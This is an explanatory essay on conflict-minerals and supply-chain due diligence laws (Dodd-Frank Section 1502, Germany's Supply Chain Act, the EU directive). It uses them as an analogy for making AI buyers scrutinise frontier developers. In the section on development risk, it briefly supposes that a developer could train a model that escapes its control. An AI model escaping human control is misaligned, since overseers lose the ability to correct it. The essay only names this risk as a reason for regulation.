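# Conflict minerals and supply-chain due diligence laws as models for choosing AI vendors

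## Why a buyer can be held responsible for a supplier's conduct

Supply-chain due diligence laws make companies answer for harm that their suppliers do to people or the environment. Due diligence here means a company's continuing work to find, prevent, track and report harm connected with its business. The United States adopted one of the first such laws in 2010, for minerals linked to wars in central Africa. France, Germany and the European Union followed with laws that cover most kinds of goods and services. Legislators wrote these laws with mines, factories and farms in mind. No legislature has yet extended the idea to the gravest risks of artificial intelligence, so applying it to them is arguing by analogy.

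In the older case, a phone maker needs capacitors, which store electric charge. Many contain tantalum, a metal that smelters refine from the ore coltan. Around 15% of the world's tantalum comes from mines near Rubaya, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. M23, an armed group that Rwanda backs, seized those mines in April 2024. The campaign group Global Witness followed the ore for a year, and allAfrica (2026) carried its findings. On the road out of Rubaya, traders must prove to M23 fighters that they have paid the group's "taxes". The ore then crosses into Rwanda, where exporters often mix it with local ore, and much of it seems to leave with papers labelling it Rwandan. Most of it goes to smelters in China. Global Witness concluded that some may have reached Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and other brands without their knowledge. M23 earned roughly $800,000 a month from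 coltan taxes and fees, according to United Nations estimates in IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda*.

Now take an insurer that pays a monthly subscription for an AI model to read claims letters. The seller is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The insurer is a buyer, meaning that it pays for AI but doesn't develop frontier models. Part of its fee helps to fund the training of the next, more capable model. The insurer plays no part in how the developer tests that model or guards it against theft. If the developer's carelessness led to a disaster, the insurer would have paid for a very small part of the work that caused it.

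### Money and reach

The first reason for putting a duty on buyers is that their money sustains the conduct. The US Congress gave this reason in the opening clause of Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 minerals law, which is reproduced in IARCP's *Dodd Frank Act Text Section 1502*. The clause declared that the mineral trade was "helping to finance conflict" marked by extreme violence in eastern Congo. The argument applies even to buyers who don't know about the violence, but it does require that purchases matter to the people doing harm. One phone maker's share of M23's income is tiny, and so is one insurer's share of an AI developer's revenue, so a law that binds a whole class of buyers has more effect than one firm acting on its scruples.

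The second reason is that courts can often reach a buyer when they cannot reach its suppliers. The Congolese government cannot police mines that it does not hold, M23 answers to no regulator, and the smelters in China and Kazakhstan are largely outside American and European jurisdiction. But a phone brand has a head office, bank accounts and often a stock exchange listing in a country with working courts. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) recognise that in a conflict zone the "host" state, where the harm happens, may lack the control to protect people. The commentary therefore gives a role to the "home" states of the companies involved. International human rights law does not generally require a home state to regulate what its companies do abroad, but it does not generally forbid this either, provided the state has a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

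On the face of it, the second reason does not carry over very well to AI. The best-known frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States and Britain, where legislatures, regulators and courts can reach them. A government that wants safer training can order the developer to change its practice and can demand information that no insurer would see, so a duty on buyers looks roundabout by comparison.

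Part of the argument still holds. A government in Berlin has less power over a laboratory in California than over an insurer in Munich, even if it can set conditions for what the laboratory sells in Germany. And a state that can regulate may choose not to. Under Principle 11 of the United Nations text, a company's responsibility exists independently of states' "abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. This answers the objection that buyers may wait for governments. But for AI, the case for a buyer's duty rests mostly on money, and such a duty makes more sense as an addition to direct regulation than as a substitute for it.

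### A duty of conduct

Most laws and guidelines in this field borrow their vocabulary from the Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Guiding Principles say that states have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies, that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and that victims should have access to a remedy. They create no new obligations in international law. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, and covers harm that the company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through a supplier. What the company should do depends on how involved it is in the harm and on its leverage, meaning its ability to change a business partner's conduct.

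The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, turned this responsibility into a procedure. Its guidance for responsible business conduct (OECD, 2018) sets out six steps and applies them to the environment, bribery and consumer protection as well as human rights. The guidance uses "adverse impact" to mean actual or potential harm in any of these areas. The phone maker might apply the steps as follows.

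1. Embed: the company adopts a policy on minerals and gives a manager the authority and budget to apply it.
2. Identify: it works out which of its parts contain tantalum, who refined the metal and where the ore could have come from.
3. Act: it stops any harm of its own and presses its suppliers to deal with theirs.
4. Track: it checks whether the pressure had any effect.
5. Communicate: it tells the public and the people affected what it found and did.
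6. Remedy: where it caused or contributed to harm, it helps to put the harm right.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat, because suppliers and local conditions change. The phone maker also does not have to examine every supplier with equal care. If a supply chain has too many companies for that, the United Nations commentary allows a business to start with the areas where the risk of harm is most significant.

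Human rights due diligence differs from the vendor checks that most large companies already run. An insurer's purchasing department will ask about risks to the insurer, such as whether an AI supplier might leak customer records, go bankrupt or expose it to a lawsuit. Due diligence in the United Nations version can be part of the same risk-management system, but only if it also covers risks to the people whom the business might harm. A supplier can easily pass the first kind of check and still fail the second, just as tantalum can make good capacitors even though it comes from Rubaya.

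Due diligence is a duty of conduct. A company meets it by taking reasonable steps in proportion to the danger, and does not have to guarantee that no supplier will do harm. A company that never looked has failed this duty even if all its suppliers are blameless. Taking these steps gives a company some protection in court because it can show that it made an effort, but the United Nations commentary warns companies not to assume that due diligence alone will fully absolve them of liability.

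A weakness of this design is that a company can complete the procedure while the harm continues. Global Witness reported, in the investigation that allAfrica carried, that audits by the Responsible Minerals Initiative had failed to detect conflict coltan in smelters' supply chains. A brand that relied on those audits may have followed much of the guidance and still bought the metal. The alternative is a guarantee of results, which few buyers could honestly give. The insurer cannot promise that a developer will never have an accident, but it can promise to ask questions, press for changes and publish what it learned.

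### Disclosure, action and import bans

Governments have turned these voluntary standards and the concerns behind them into three kinds of law, which differ in how much they demand.

The lightest kind of law, which includes Section 1502, requires a company only to disclose. As the IEA's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* summarises it, companies must disclose whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold necessary to their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. They may still buy the minerals. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 similarly requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their supply chains, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Disclosure laws depend on others, such as investors, customers or campaign groups, to read the reports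 and react.

A second group of laws obliges companies to act on what they find. France passed the first general law of this type in 2017. It requires the largest French companies to draw up, publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" for serious harm in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A court can order a company to comply. Germany's Supply Chain Act of 2021 and the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 belong to the same group.

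Import bans apply to the goods themselves. Under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang is the product of forced labour, and they refuse it entry. To import and sell the goods, the buyer must overturn that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that they were made without forced labour. A well-run compliance department does not make up for missing evidence.

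A disclosure law would require the insurer to publish which developers it pays and what it knows about their safety. A law like France's would require it to investigate those developers and use whatever leverage it has over them. A ban would keep a developer's models off the market until someone proved that they met a standard. All three are hypothetical, and no law now requires a buyer to examine a developer for catastrophic risk.

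### Risk from use and risk from development

Buyers of AI have official guidance, but most of it concerns risk from use, which arises from what the buyer does with the system rather than from the supplier's conduct. If an insurer's model rejects valid claims from people with foreign names, or the insurer feeds it medical records without permission, the insurer's own decisions contribute to the harm. The insurer can test the system on past claims, have staff review refusals, or switch the system off.

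Risk from development arises from how the developer builds, tests, secures and releases its models, whoever buys them. Thieves might copy a powerful model because the developer protected it badly. A developer might release a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or train one that escapes its control. The insurer would not reduce any of these dangers by handling claims more carefully. A rough test is whether the risk would disappear if the insurer cancelled its subscription. The risk from its own use would, while the risk from development would remain almost unchanged. The two can share a cause, since a flaw in training may affect both the insurer's claims letters and far more dangerous uses, but different people have to act to remove them.

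The conflict minerals laws address the equivalent of risk from AI development. A phone containing tantalum from Rubaya does not endanger its owner, and the harm lies in how the metal came to market. Official guidance for AI buyers tends to focus on risk from use instead. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to states and businesses that acquire AI but do not develop it. It concentrates on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. It does not directly cover development, though it notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of a system's life.

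The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) extends the six steps to the whole AI industry. The OECD said when it introduced the guidance that all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it. The guidance sorts companies into suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, developers and operators of AI systems, and users. The insurer is a user. The guidance recommends that users weigh the risks of their AI systems against the other risks in their business, and they may put other topics first if the AI system isn't linked to significant risks. An insurer that considered only its claims letters could reasonably give AI a low priority. The guidance is also voluntary, and the OECD cautions companies against treating it as a blueprint for legal compliance.

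Hardware is the one place where the mineral trade and the AI industry meet. In September 2026, Global Witness warned that demand from AI and data centres could worsen the harm from coltan mining (press release, allAfrica, 2026). That is a conventional minerals problem, and the OECD leaves it to separate guidance on raw materials.

Catastrophic risk is the development risk that is hardest to fit into this body of law. It is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Some buyers, such as a biology laboratory, could cause such harm through their own use of AI, but for an insurer or a retailer nearly all of the risk comes from the developer. Under the United Nations principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and whether anyone can remedy it, and a catastrophe would rank at the top on all three. People disagree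 about how likely one is. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's models, has dismissed such fears. Investigators could estimate how many tonnes of coltan left Rubaya each month, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a rate.

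## How the US conflict minerals rule works

Congress left the details of Section 1502 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC adopted Rule 13p-1 in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports under it in 2014. Because the rule requires only disclosure, a company can comply by reporting accurately, even if it bought metal from a mine that an armed group controls. Other laws, such as sanctions against named groups, may still forbid the purchase.

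The SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012), which adopted the rule, mentions a stronger proposal, a 2008 Senate bill that would have banned imports of certain products containing coltan or tin ore mined in Congo by groups responsible for serious abuses. Congress chose disclosure instead. As the SEC understood it, publicity was supposed to make companies more careful about their suppliers and so reduce the armed groups' income.

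### Which companies and products the rule covers

The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, chiefly those with shares or bonds on American markets. Foreign companies that file have the same duties as American ones, and small companies are not exempt. A privately owned firm that doesn't file these reports is exempt, even if it makes the same phones as a listed company. The SEC conceded that this might put listed companies at a disadvantage.

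The rule covers a company only if it also makes a product that needs tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold (3TG), or contracts with someone else to make it. The SEC included contracts because a phone brand could otherwise escape the rule by outsourcing its manufacturing. Whether a company that contracts out is covered depends on how much influence it has over the materials and parts. A brand that chooses its phones' components is covered, but the SEC explained in a plain-language summary that a shop is not covered if it only puts its own label on a generic product. If a legislature copied this test for AI, an insurer with a standard AI subscription would be more like the shop than the brand.

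The SEC offers guidance on when a mineral is "necessary" to a product but no strict definition. Someone must have added the mineral on purpose, and the product must need it to do what people generally expect of the product. The tin in a phone's solder and the tantalum in its capacitors qualify. Decorative gold counts if decoration is the product's main purpose, as it is for a necklace. A metal used in manufacturing but absent from the finished product, such as the tungsten in a factory's cutting tools, falls outside the rule. The SEC set no minimum quantity because products often contain very little of these metals, and it feared that a threshold would defeat the rule's purpose.

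The label "conflict mineral" is misleading because the rule applies it to 3TG from anywhere. Gold from a Canadian mine is legally a conflict mineral even though there is no war there. Mining and metals companies complained that the label tainted whole industries, but the SEC kept it.

### From inquiry to report

A company covered by the rule must carry out a "reasonable country of origin inquiry" to find out whether any of its 3TG came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or one of the nine countries that border it, including Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method, but the inquiry must be carried out in good faith and reasonably designed to find the answer.

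A company with no reason to believe that its metal came from the region does not have to investigate further. It describes its inquiry and the result on Form SD, a short disclosure form, and posts the same information on its website. The same applies if the company reasonably believes that the metal is recycled or scrap, which the rule treats as conflict free.

A company that knows its metal came from the region, or has reason to believe that it may have, must exercise due diligence on the metal's source and chain of custody, meaning the sequence of businesses that held the mineral between the mine and the product. The company must follow a recognised framework, and the only one the SEC knew of in 2012 was the OECD's guidance on minerals from conflict zones. If the due diligence shows that the metal came from elsewhere, a description on Form SD is enough. Otherwise the company must attach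 a Conflict Minerals Report. The report describes the due diligence and any products that the company has not found to be "DRC conflict free", along with the smelters that processed the metal, the country of origin and the efforts to locate the mine.

A product can contain Congolese tantalum and still be "DRC conflict free", which means that its minerals did not directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups in the region. A company therefore needs to know who controlled the mine and the road out of it. This is much harder to establish than the country of origin.

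The 2012 text also requires an independent audit of the Conflict Minerals Report. The auditor only gives an opinion on whether the company designed its due diligence to match the framework and whether it did what the report describes. Nobody has to verify where the tantalum came from, so an auditor could approve a report in which a company accurately describes sound procedures that failed to identify the mine.

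Few companies ever needed this audit. For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, the SEC let companies call products "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit. In April 2014, after the court decision described below, SEC staff said that a company would need an audit only if it chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

Companies "file" these documents in the legal sense, so investors can sue them over false or misleading statements. The legal risk therefore lies mainly in what a company says about its minerals. A phone maker does not break any rule by admitting that it could not trace its tantalum, though it may get bad press.

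### The ruling on compelled speech

The National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group, sued the SEC over the rule and lost on nearly everything. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first ruled in April 2014 and reprinted that ruling with its second, *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015). The judges accepted the rule's lack of a minimum quantity, its coverage of companies that outsource their manufacturing, and its requirement that companies investigate on mere suspicion. They reasoned that without this requirement, a company could come across warning signs and never follow them up. They also excused the SEC for not quantifying the rule's benefits, since these would arise "half-a-world away" in a conflict about which little reliable information existed.

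The association won only on the rule's requirement that companies state, in their reports and on their websites, that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from having to voice a message they reject. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote, "Products and minerals do not fight conflicts." The court considered the label a metaphor for moral responsibility, and a company that abhorred the war might sincerely deny any responsibility for it.

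Later in 2014 the full court upheld a law requiring meat labels to show where the animal was raised, and the SEC and Amnesty International asked the three judges in the conflict minerals case to reconsider. In August 2015 the judges confirmed their decision by two votes to one. The majority held that the lenient test the full court had used for meat labels covered advertising and labels at the point of sale, but not a yearly filing. They added that the rule would fail even under that test, because the government had not shown that the disclosures would reduce the suffering in Congo. Congress had held no hearings on the likely effects of Section 1502 before passing it. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that companies make many disclosures about their products to investors and that nobody thinks these raise serious constitutional problems.

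The ruling left the other disclosures in place, and the association had not objected to them on free speech grounds. An American law that made an insurer name its AI supplier would therefore be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than one that made it declare the supplier "not found to be safe". The court's demand for evidence would also be hard to meet for any compelled warning about catastrophic risk, because nobody could point to past cases in which such warnings had worked.

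The judges had objected to a single phrase, but their decision had much wider effects in practice. On 3 April 2017 a district court entered the final judgment and sent the matter back to the SEC, as Ropes & Gray's *SEC Issues Updated Statement on Conflict Minerals Rule* (2017) recounts. The SEC's acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, asked the staff to recommend a response and in particular to look for a different description that would satisfy the court, according to Weil's *Conflict Minerals Update* (2017). Meanwhile the staff issued what Morrison (2017), in *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*, called a "partial non-enforcement policy". They would not recommend action against companies that skipped the due diligence and the Conflict Minerals Report, which together made up the most demanding part of the rule.

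That position has lasted more than nine years. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, found no notable regulatory change since the 2017 statement. Companies must still carry out the origin inquiry and file Form SD. The rest of the rule has not been repealed. Since the relief is only a statement by staff about what they will recommend, the SEC could withdraw it without action by Congress.

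### Why the checks centre on smelters

A phone maker can seldom trace a capacitor back to a mine through its suppliers. Eastern Congo alone has hundreds of mining sites. Their ore passes through local traders and exporters to a smelter, which melts material from many sources together, and after that nobody can tell from the metal which mine supplied it. The metal then goes to thousands of component makers. Only a few hundred smelters and refiners in the world handle 3TG, so they form a control point, a stage where most of the product passes through a few companies. They are also the last businesses to see the ore and its papers while its origin can still be checked. Frontier AI developers are also few, which makes the smelter audit a tempting model for checking them.

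The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the main audit scheme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Outside audit firms examine a smelter's sourcing policy, purchase records and checks on suppliers against a standard based on the OECD guidance. They also compare the quantities that went in and came out, since a smelter that sells more tantalum than its declared purchases could yield must have another source. The initiative publishes a list of "conformant" facilities, so hundreds of brands can rely on one audit instead of each sending inspectors. A smelter that drops off the list may lose many customers at once. The London Bullion Market Association runs a similar scheme for gold refiners.

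The audit in the SEC's rule looks at the phone maker's own report, while these audits look at the smelter, which is closer to the ore. The smelter's auditor still depends on documents from further up the chain. For tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and Rwanda, many of those documents come from ITSCI, a programme that the tin and tantalum industries set up. Government agents seal sacks of ore with numbered tags at the mine and again at a trader's depot, and they record the weights. The smelter can then match each sack to a mine.

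But the tag identifies only the sack, so an agent who sells tags, or ignores a trader bringing in ore from another site, can make illegal ore appear legal. Global Witness alleged in a 2022 investigation that ITSCI had laundered minerals this way on a large scale, and ITSCI rejected the allegation. Aloys Tegera and other researchers wrote in a 2014 open letter, which the D.C. Circuit quoted, that tracing and certification had reached only a small fraction of eastern Congo's mining sites. Miners elsewhere had to sell illegally or stop work.

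Smuggling defeats the system even when everyone at the official mine is honest. Coltan smuggled from Rubaya can reach a smelter with Rwandan papers that are in order. Gold is a bigger problem because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The US government has struggled with the same problem. Section 1502 required the Department of Commerce to list every facility in the world that processes conflict minerals. In September 2014 the department produced a list of known 3TG processors, but said it could not tell which of them handled minerals that financed the war. A phone maker that buys from a smelter through several layers of suppliers is unlikely to do much better by itself.

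### A phone maker's filing year

Each report covers products whose manufacture ended in that calendar year. Apple's latest filing shows what remains of the process. According to its *Form SD* (2026), Apple required every supplier that used 3TG in Apple products in 2025 to complete the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, the industry's standard form. Apple used the answers to map its supply chain back to the smelters and refiners and, where it could get the information, to the mines. It then compared the result with data from the two audit schemes, a survey of smelters, public sources and figures from the US Geological Survey.

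Apple ran into the mixing problem here. Smelters report the countries of origin for all the material they process for all their customers, not for the metal that ends up in an iPhone. Apple therefore "cannot always determine" where the 3TG in a particular part came from, and it concluded that some may have originated in Congo or a neighbouring country.

Under the 2012 text, that conclusion would require due diligence and, unless that resolved the doubt, a Conflict Minerals Report. Apple says it carried out due diligence, but in its filing of 28 May 2026 it cited the 2017 staff statement, attached no report and named no smelters. A year earlier, Apple's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2025) stated that every smelter the company had identified took part in an outside audit for the tenth year running. Other companies still attach a report, including Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment,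 which included one with its *Form SD* for 2025.

Apple still checks its supply chain, and counted 230 audits of smelters, refiners and materials processors in its yearly progress report on suppliers (Apple, 2026). It requires all identified 3TG smelters to undergo an independent audit every year, and if one will not meet its standards, Apple works through its suppliers to end the relationship. However, a smelter can take part in an audit without passing it. Outsiders also have less information to check Apple's account now that the company no longer publishes the full report.

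Apple's main finding was that it had "no reasonable basis for concluding" that any smelter in its supply chain had financed or benefited armed groups. AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use* contrasts this with legal complaints in 2024 and a lawsuit in 2025. The contradiction is weaker than the headline suggests, because the finding and the complaints could both be true. Global Witness concluded that coltan from Rubaya may have reached Apple without its knowledge, and if the audits missed that ore, Apple would have had no basis for a different finding.

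### What compliance has cost

In 2012 the SEC expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on compliance at first and $207 million to $609 million in each later year. It also recognized that these costs might lead companies to buy metal only from outside the region, since they could then avoid filing a Conflict Minerals Report.

The most widely quoted figure for actual spending is about $709 million and six million staff hours. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it in August 2015, but the data are older. Researchers at Tulane University surveyed companies in June 2014, just after the first filing deadline, and scaled up the answers of 112 companies to the roughly 1,300 that had filed. The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, a post on a law blog, gives the breakdown:

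| Type of spending | Estimated total to June 2014 |
|---|---|
| Companies' own staff time | $420.8 million |
| Outside help other than IT | $150.0 million |
| IT systems for tracing and reporting | $97.5 million |
| Analysis of IT needs | $40.9 million |
| Independent audits of the reports | $0.65 million |

Companies spent an average of $545,962 each. Those with revenue below $100 million spent $190,330, according to JD Supra's *Tulane Releases Study on First Year*. That is about a third of what large companies spent, so the burden on smaller companies was far heavier relative to their size.

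The total is well below the SEC's forecast, but it covers only the companies that filed, not the suppliers that had to answer their questions. Its margin of error is also wide because fewer than one filer in ten replied. Much of the spending went on setting up systems that companies do not have to rebuild every year, and almost none paid for the audits that critics had feared. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the rule costs today, now that companies can skip its most demanding part. Companies still made 1,017 filings in 2023, GAO found, though many could not say where their minerals came from.

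### The campaign to end the rule

Critics in Congress want to remove what is left of the rule. In January 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced H.R. 7085, which would repeal the disclosure requirement immediately on enactment. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 on 22 January.

The timeline in Congress Docket's *H.R. 7085* (2026) shows that the committee sent its report to the House on 19 March and that the bill joined the list of those awaiting a vote. It shows no later action. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), carries the same calendar number as the timeline, and PolicyRisk's *HR7085* still listed no recorded vote in July. CDX, a company that runs a materials reporting system, announced in its *Regulatory News* (2026) on 19 March that the bill had passed the House and gone to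 the Senate, but it probably mistook the committee's report for passage by the full House.

On 2 June 2026 Huizenga and the committee's chairman, French Hill, also asked President Trump to terminate the disclosure requirement, or at least to revise or waive it, in a letter published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026). They argued that the rule had driven American companies out of central Africa and left its minerals to China, and that the resulting market was "Africa-free" rather than conflict-free. They also blamed the rule for worsening violence and poverty. They repeated the $709 million figure without mentioning that it dates from the first round of filings.

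To terminate the requirement, the president must certify that no armed groups are still directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. The letter points to the peace agreement that Congo and Rwanda signed in 2025 with American help, but M23's income from Rubaya would make such a certification hard to justify. To waive the requirement for up to two years, the president need only find that a waiver serves American national security. The repeal bill would end the requirement permanently, but it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Unless the president or Congress acts, companies must file again by the start of June 2027.

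## How the German and EU laws make buyers act on what they find

A phone maker that learns it may have bought tantalum from Rubaya can satisfy the US rule by reporting this accurately. German law, by contrast, requires companies to try to prevent or end the harm they find in their supply chains, and an authority can fine them if they don't try. The EU has adopted a similar law for all its member states. German officials have since scaled back enforcement of their law, though it remains in force. The EU directive will apply to far fewer companies than legislators planned in 2024, and to none before July 2029.

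### Which companies and rights the German act covers

In 2016 the German government asked companies to apply the United Nations' Guiding Principles voluntarily, but its 2020 survey found that fewer than a fifth of companies with more than 500 employees were doing what it expected. The official guidance, CSR in Deutschland's *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (2025), concludes that voluntary commitments were not enough.

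In June 2021 the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed the *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021), known as the Supply Chain Act or by its German abbreviation, LkSG. The act took effect in January 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and a year later the threshold fell to 1,000. It also covers foreign companies whose German branches have that many staff. Employees of foreign subsidiaries don't count, so a retailer with 900 staff in Germany and 50,000 in subsidiaries elsewhere is exempt.

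The act protects rights taken from international conventions. It names eleven prohibitions, including those on child labour, forced labour, unsafe workplaces, the suppression of trade unions, unlawful evictions and pollution that damages people's health or food supply. A twelfth covers any other conduct that directly threatens a protected right in a particularly serious way and is obviously unlawful. A separate list deals with mercury, long-lasting toxic chemicals and hazardous waste. A risk counts only if the facts make it sufficiently probable that someone is about to violate one of the prohibitions.

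The supply chain includes every step, in Germany or abroad, that is "necessary" to make a company's products or provide its services. Under the official guidance, this includes even a manufacturer's office supplies, so an AI subscription arguably counts too.

### From the yearly risk analysis to the end of a contract

Suppose the phone maker has 2,000 employees in Germany and buys its capacitors from a factory in Malaysia. It must put someone in charge of monitoring human rights risks, and its senior managers must ask about that person's work at least once a year. Every year, it must also analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers, meaning those it has a contract with. It must repeat the analysis whenever it has to expect the risks to change significantly, for instance because it is launching a new product.

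The phone maker doesn't have to address every risk at once. It ranks risks by how severe, reversible and probable the violation is, how much the company contributes to it, and how much influence the company has over the supplier. The official guidance calls influence one of the main considerations, so a company may treat a risk as less urgent if the supplier depends little on its orders.

If the analysis finds a risk, the company must take preventive measures. Its senior management adopts a public position on human rights, and its purchasing department considers human rights when choosing suppliers. The company gets the Malaysian factory to promise to meet the company's standards and pass them on to the factory's own suppliers. The contract should also provide for training and inspections. The company has to review its own purchasing practices, because its demands for impossible delivery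 dates may be causing the forced overtime it has prohibited.

A company must take remedial action when a violation has happened or is about to happen. If the violation is in its own German operations, the company must end it. The company may be unable to end a violation at a direct supplier, so the act requires a plan with a concrete timetable. The company must consider working out the plan with the supplier, acting with other customers to gain influence, and suspending the relationship while the supplier makes changes.

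The company has to end the relationship only if the violation is very serious, the plan has failed by its own deadline, no milder measure is available and there is no prospect of gaining more influence. German legislators set these conditions because they wanted companies to stay and press for improvement.

The phone maker has a lighter duty towards the mine that supplied the tantalum, because it has no contract with the mine. It does not need to include such indirect suppliers in its yearly analysis, but it must act when it has "substantiated knowledge", which the act defines as actual indications that a violation may be possible. An investigation that traced ore from a mine with child labour to the factory's smelter might well be enough. The company would then have to analyse the risk, take preventive measures towards those responsible, and draw up a plan to prevent, end or reduce the harm.

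This arrangement spares companies from investigating thousands of distant businesses, but it also gives them a reason not to look closely, since a company that knows less has fewer duties. The complaints procedure partly corrects for this. Every company under the act must let people report violations, including those at indirect suppliers, so a miner could notify the phone maker. The company must publish the procedure's rules and appoint impartial people to run it, who must keep the complainant's identity confidential, confirm receipt of the complaint and discuss the facts with the complainant.

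These are duties of conduct, so a company that has made appropriate efforts cannot be prosecuted if a violation happens anyway, according to CSR in Deutschland.

### BAFA's powers

The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, or BAFA, enforces the act. It can open an investigation on its own initiative, and it must act if someone makes a substantiated claim that a company's failure to comply has violated their rights or is about to do so. Its staff may enter offices during working hours, inspect records, and demand documents about suppliers that the company has a contractual right to obtain. BAFA can order a company to submit a corrective plan within three months or to take specific steps.

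The act makes 13 failures punishable, from skipping the risk analysis to submitting a report late. Individuals can be fined up to €800,000, and for the more serious offences the limit for a company is ten times the limit for an individual. Companies with an average turnover above €400 million can be fined up to 2% of that turnover if they take no remedial action in their own business or at a direct supplier. A company is normally also barred from public contracts for up to three years if its fine reaches a threshold, which starts at €175,000 and is higher for more serious offences.

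Companies also have to publish a yearly report on the risks they found, what they did about them and whether it worked. BAFA checked these reports until 2025.

The act itself gives victims no claim for damages, but they can still sue under other laws. If a right of paramount importance is at stake, they may authorise a German trade union or campaign group to bring the case for them.

### How the EU directive finds and ranks harm

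The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) in 2024 and cut it back in February 2026. Member states must write its requirements into their own laws. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) combines the original text with the changes.

The amended directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of more than €1.5 billion. Companies from elsewhere are covered if their turnover inside the EU is more than €1.5 billion, however many employees they have. An American phone maker with sales that large in the EU would have the same duties as a European one. Banks and insurers count as companies too. Each company is responsible for its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which includes upstream partners who help produce its goods or provide its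 services.

In the first step, scoping, the company uses only reasonably available information to find where harm is most likely and most severe across all these businesses. A large phone maker might pick out mining in central Africa and factories that employ migrant workers. It then assesses those areas in depth and can skip the rest.

Under the EU law, a mine several tiers away can thus be a buyer's first priority, whereas under the German act it would receive no attention until somebody raised a concern. The law firm Noerr's *CSDDD* (2026) explains that the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had wanted to limit the duties largely to direct partners. The final text doesn't contain that limit, and the duty to look beyond direct partners may be the most important part of the original design to have survived.

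But the amended directive lets a company request information from a partner only if the information is necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company must first try to get the information in other ways. Partners can refuse to reveal trade secrets, but they must still provide the essential facts needed to identify harm. They never have to hand over classified information.

The word "or" in these provisions has already caused a dispute. Where harm is "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas, the company may begin with those that involve direct partners. Read literally, this would let the phone maker start with a direct supplier even if an equally severe harm was far more likely elsewhere in its supply chain. Germany, supported by the Netherlands, entered a statement in the minutes of the Council of the European Union that both conditions must hold.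 The statement does not change the wording, so a court may eventually have to decide.

Under the EU law, a company that cannot deal with every problem at once ranks them by likelihood and severity, and severity means much the same as in the Guiding Principles. German law also counts the company's influence over the partner in this ranking, but under the EU law that influence matters only when the company chooses its measures. Nobody can fine the company merely for leaving a less significant problem until later.

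### What the directive requires companies to do about harm

The company must take "appropriate" measures, meaning those that are reasonably available to it, can work, and match the severity and likelihood of the harm. To prevent harm, or to end harm that is already happening, it may need to do several things:

- draw up an action plan with deadlines and indicators of progress;
- seek a contractual promise from direct partners to follow its code of conduct, and check that they keep it;
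- change its own purchasing practices, or invest in better facilities;
- support small suppliers, with money if the new standards would threaten their survival;
- work with other companies, especially where it could achieve little alone.

A company can use outside audits or an industry scheme to check whether its partners keep their promises. If it has a small supplier audited, the company normally has to pay for the audit. Using an audit or scheme does not protect the company from liability. For example, a phone maker that relied on a smelter audit could still lose in court if national law made it responsible for what the audit missed.

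The directive also requires companies to have a complaints procedure. If a complaint is well-founded, the company must treat the harm it describes as harm the company has identified and must address. People who complain about severe harm have the right to meet company representatives. If the company caused the harm, alone or jointly with others, it must remedy that harm. If only a partner caused it, the company may choose to offer a remedy or press the partner to provide one.

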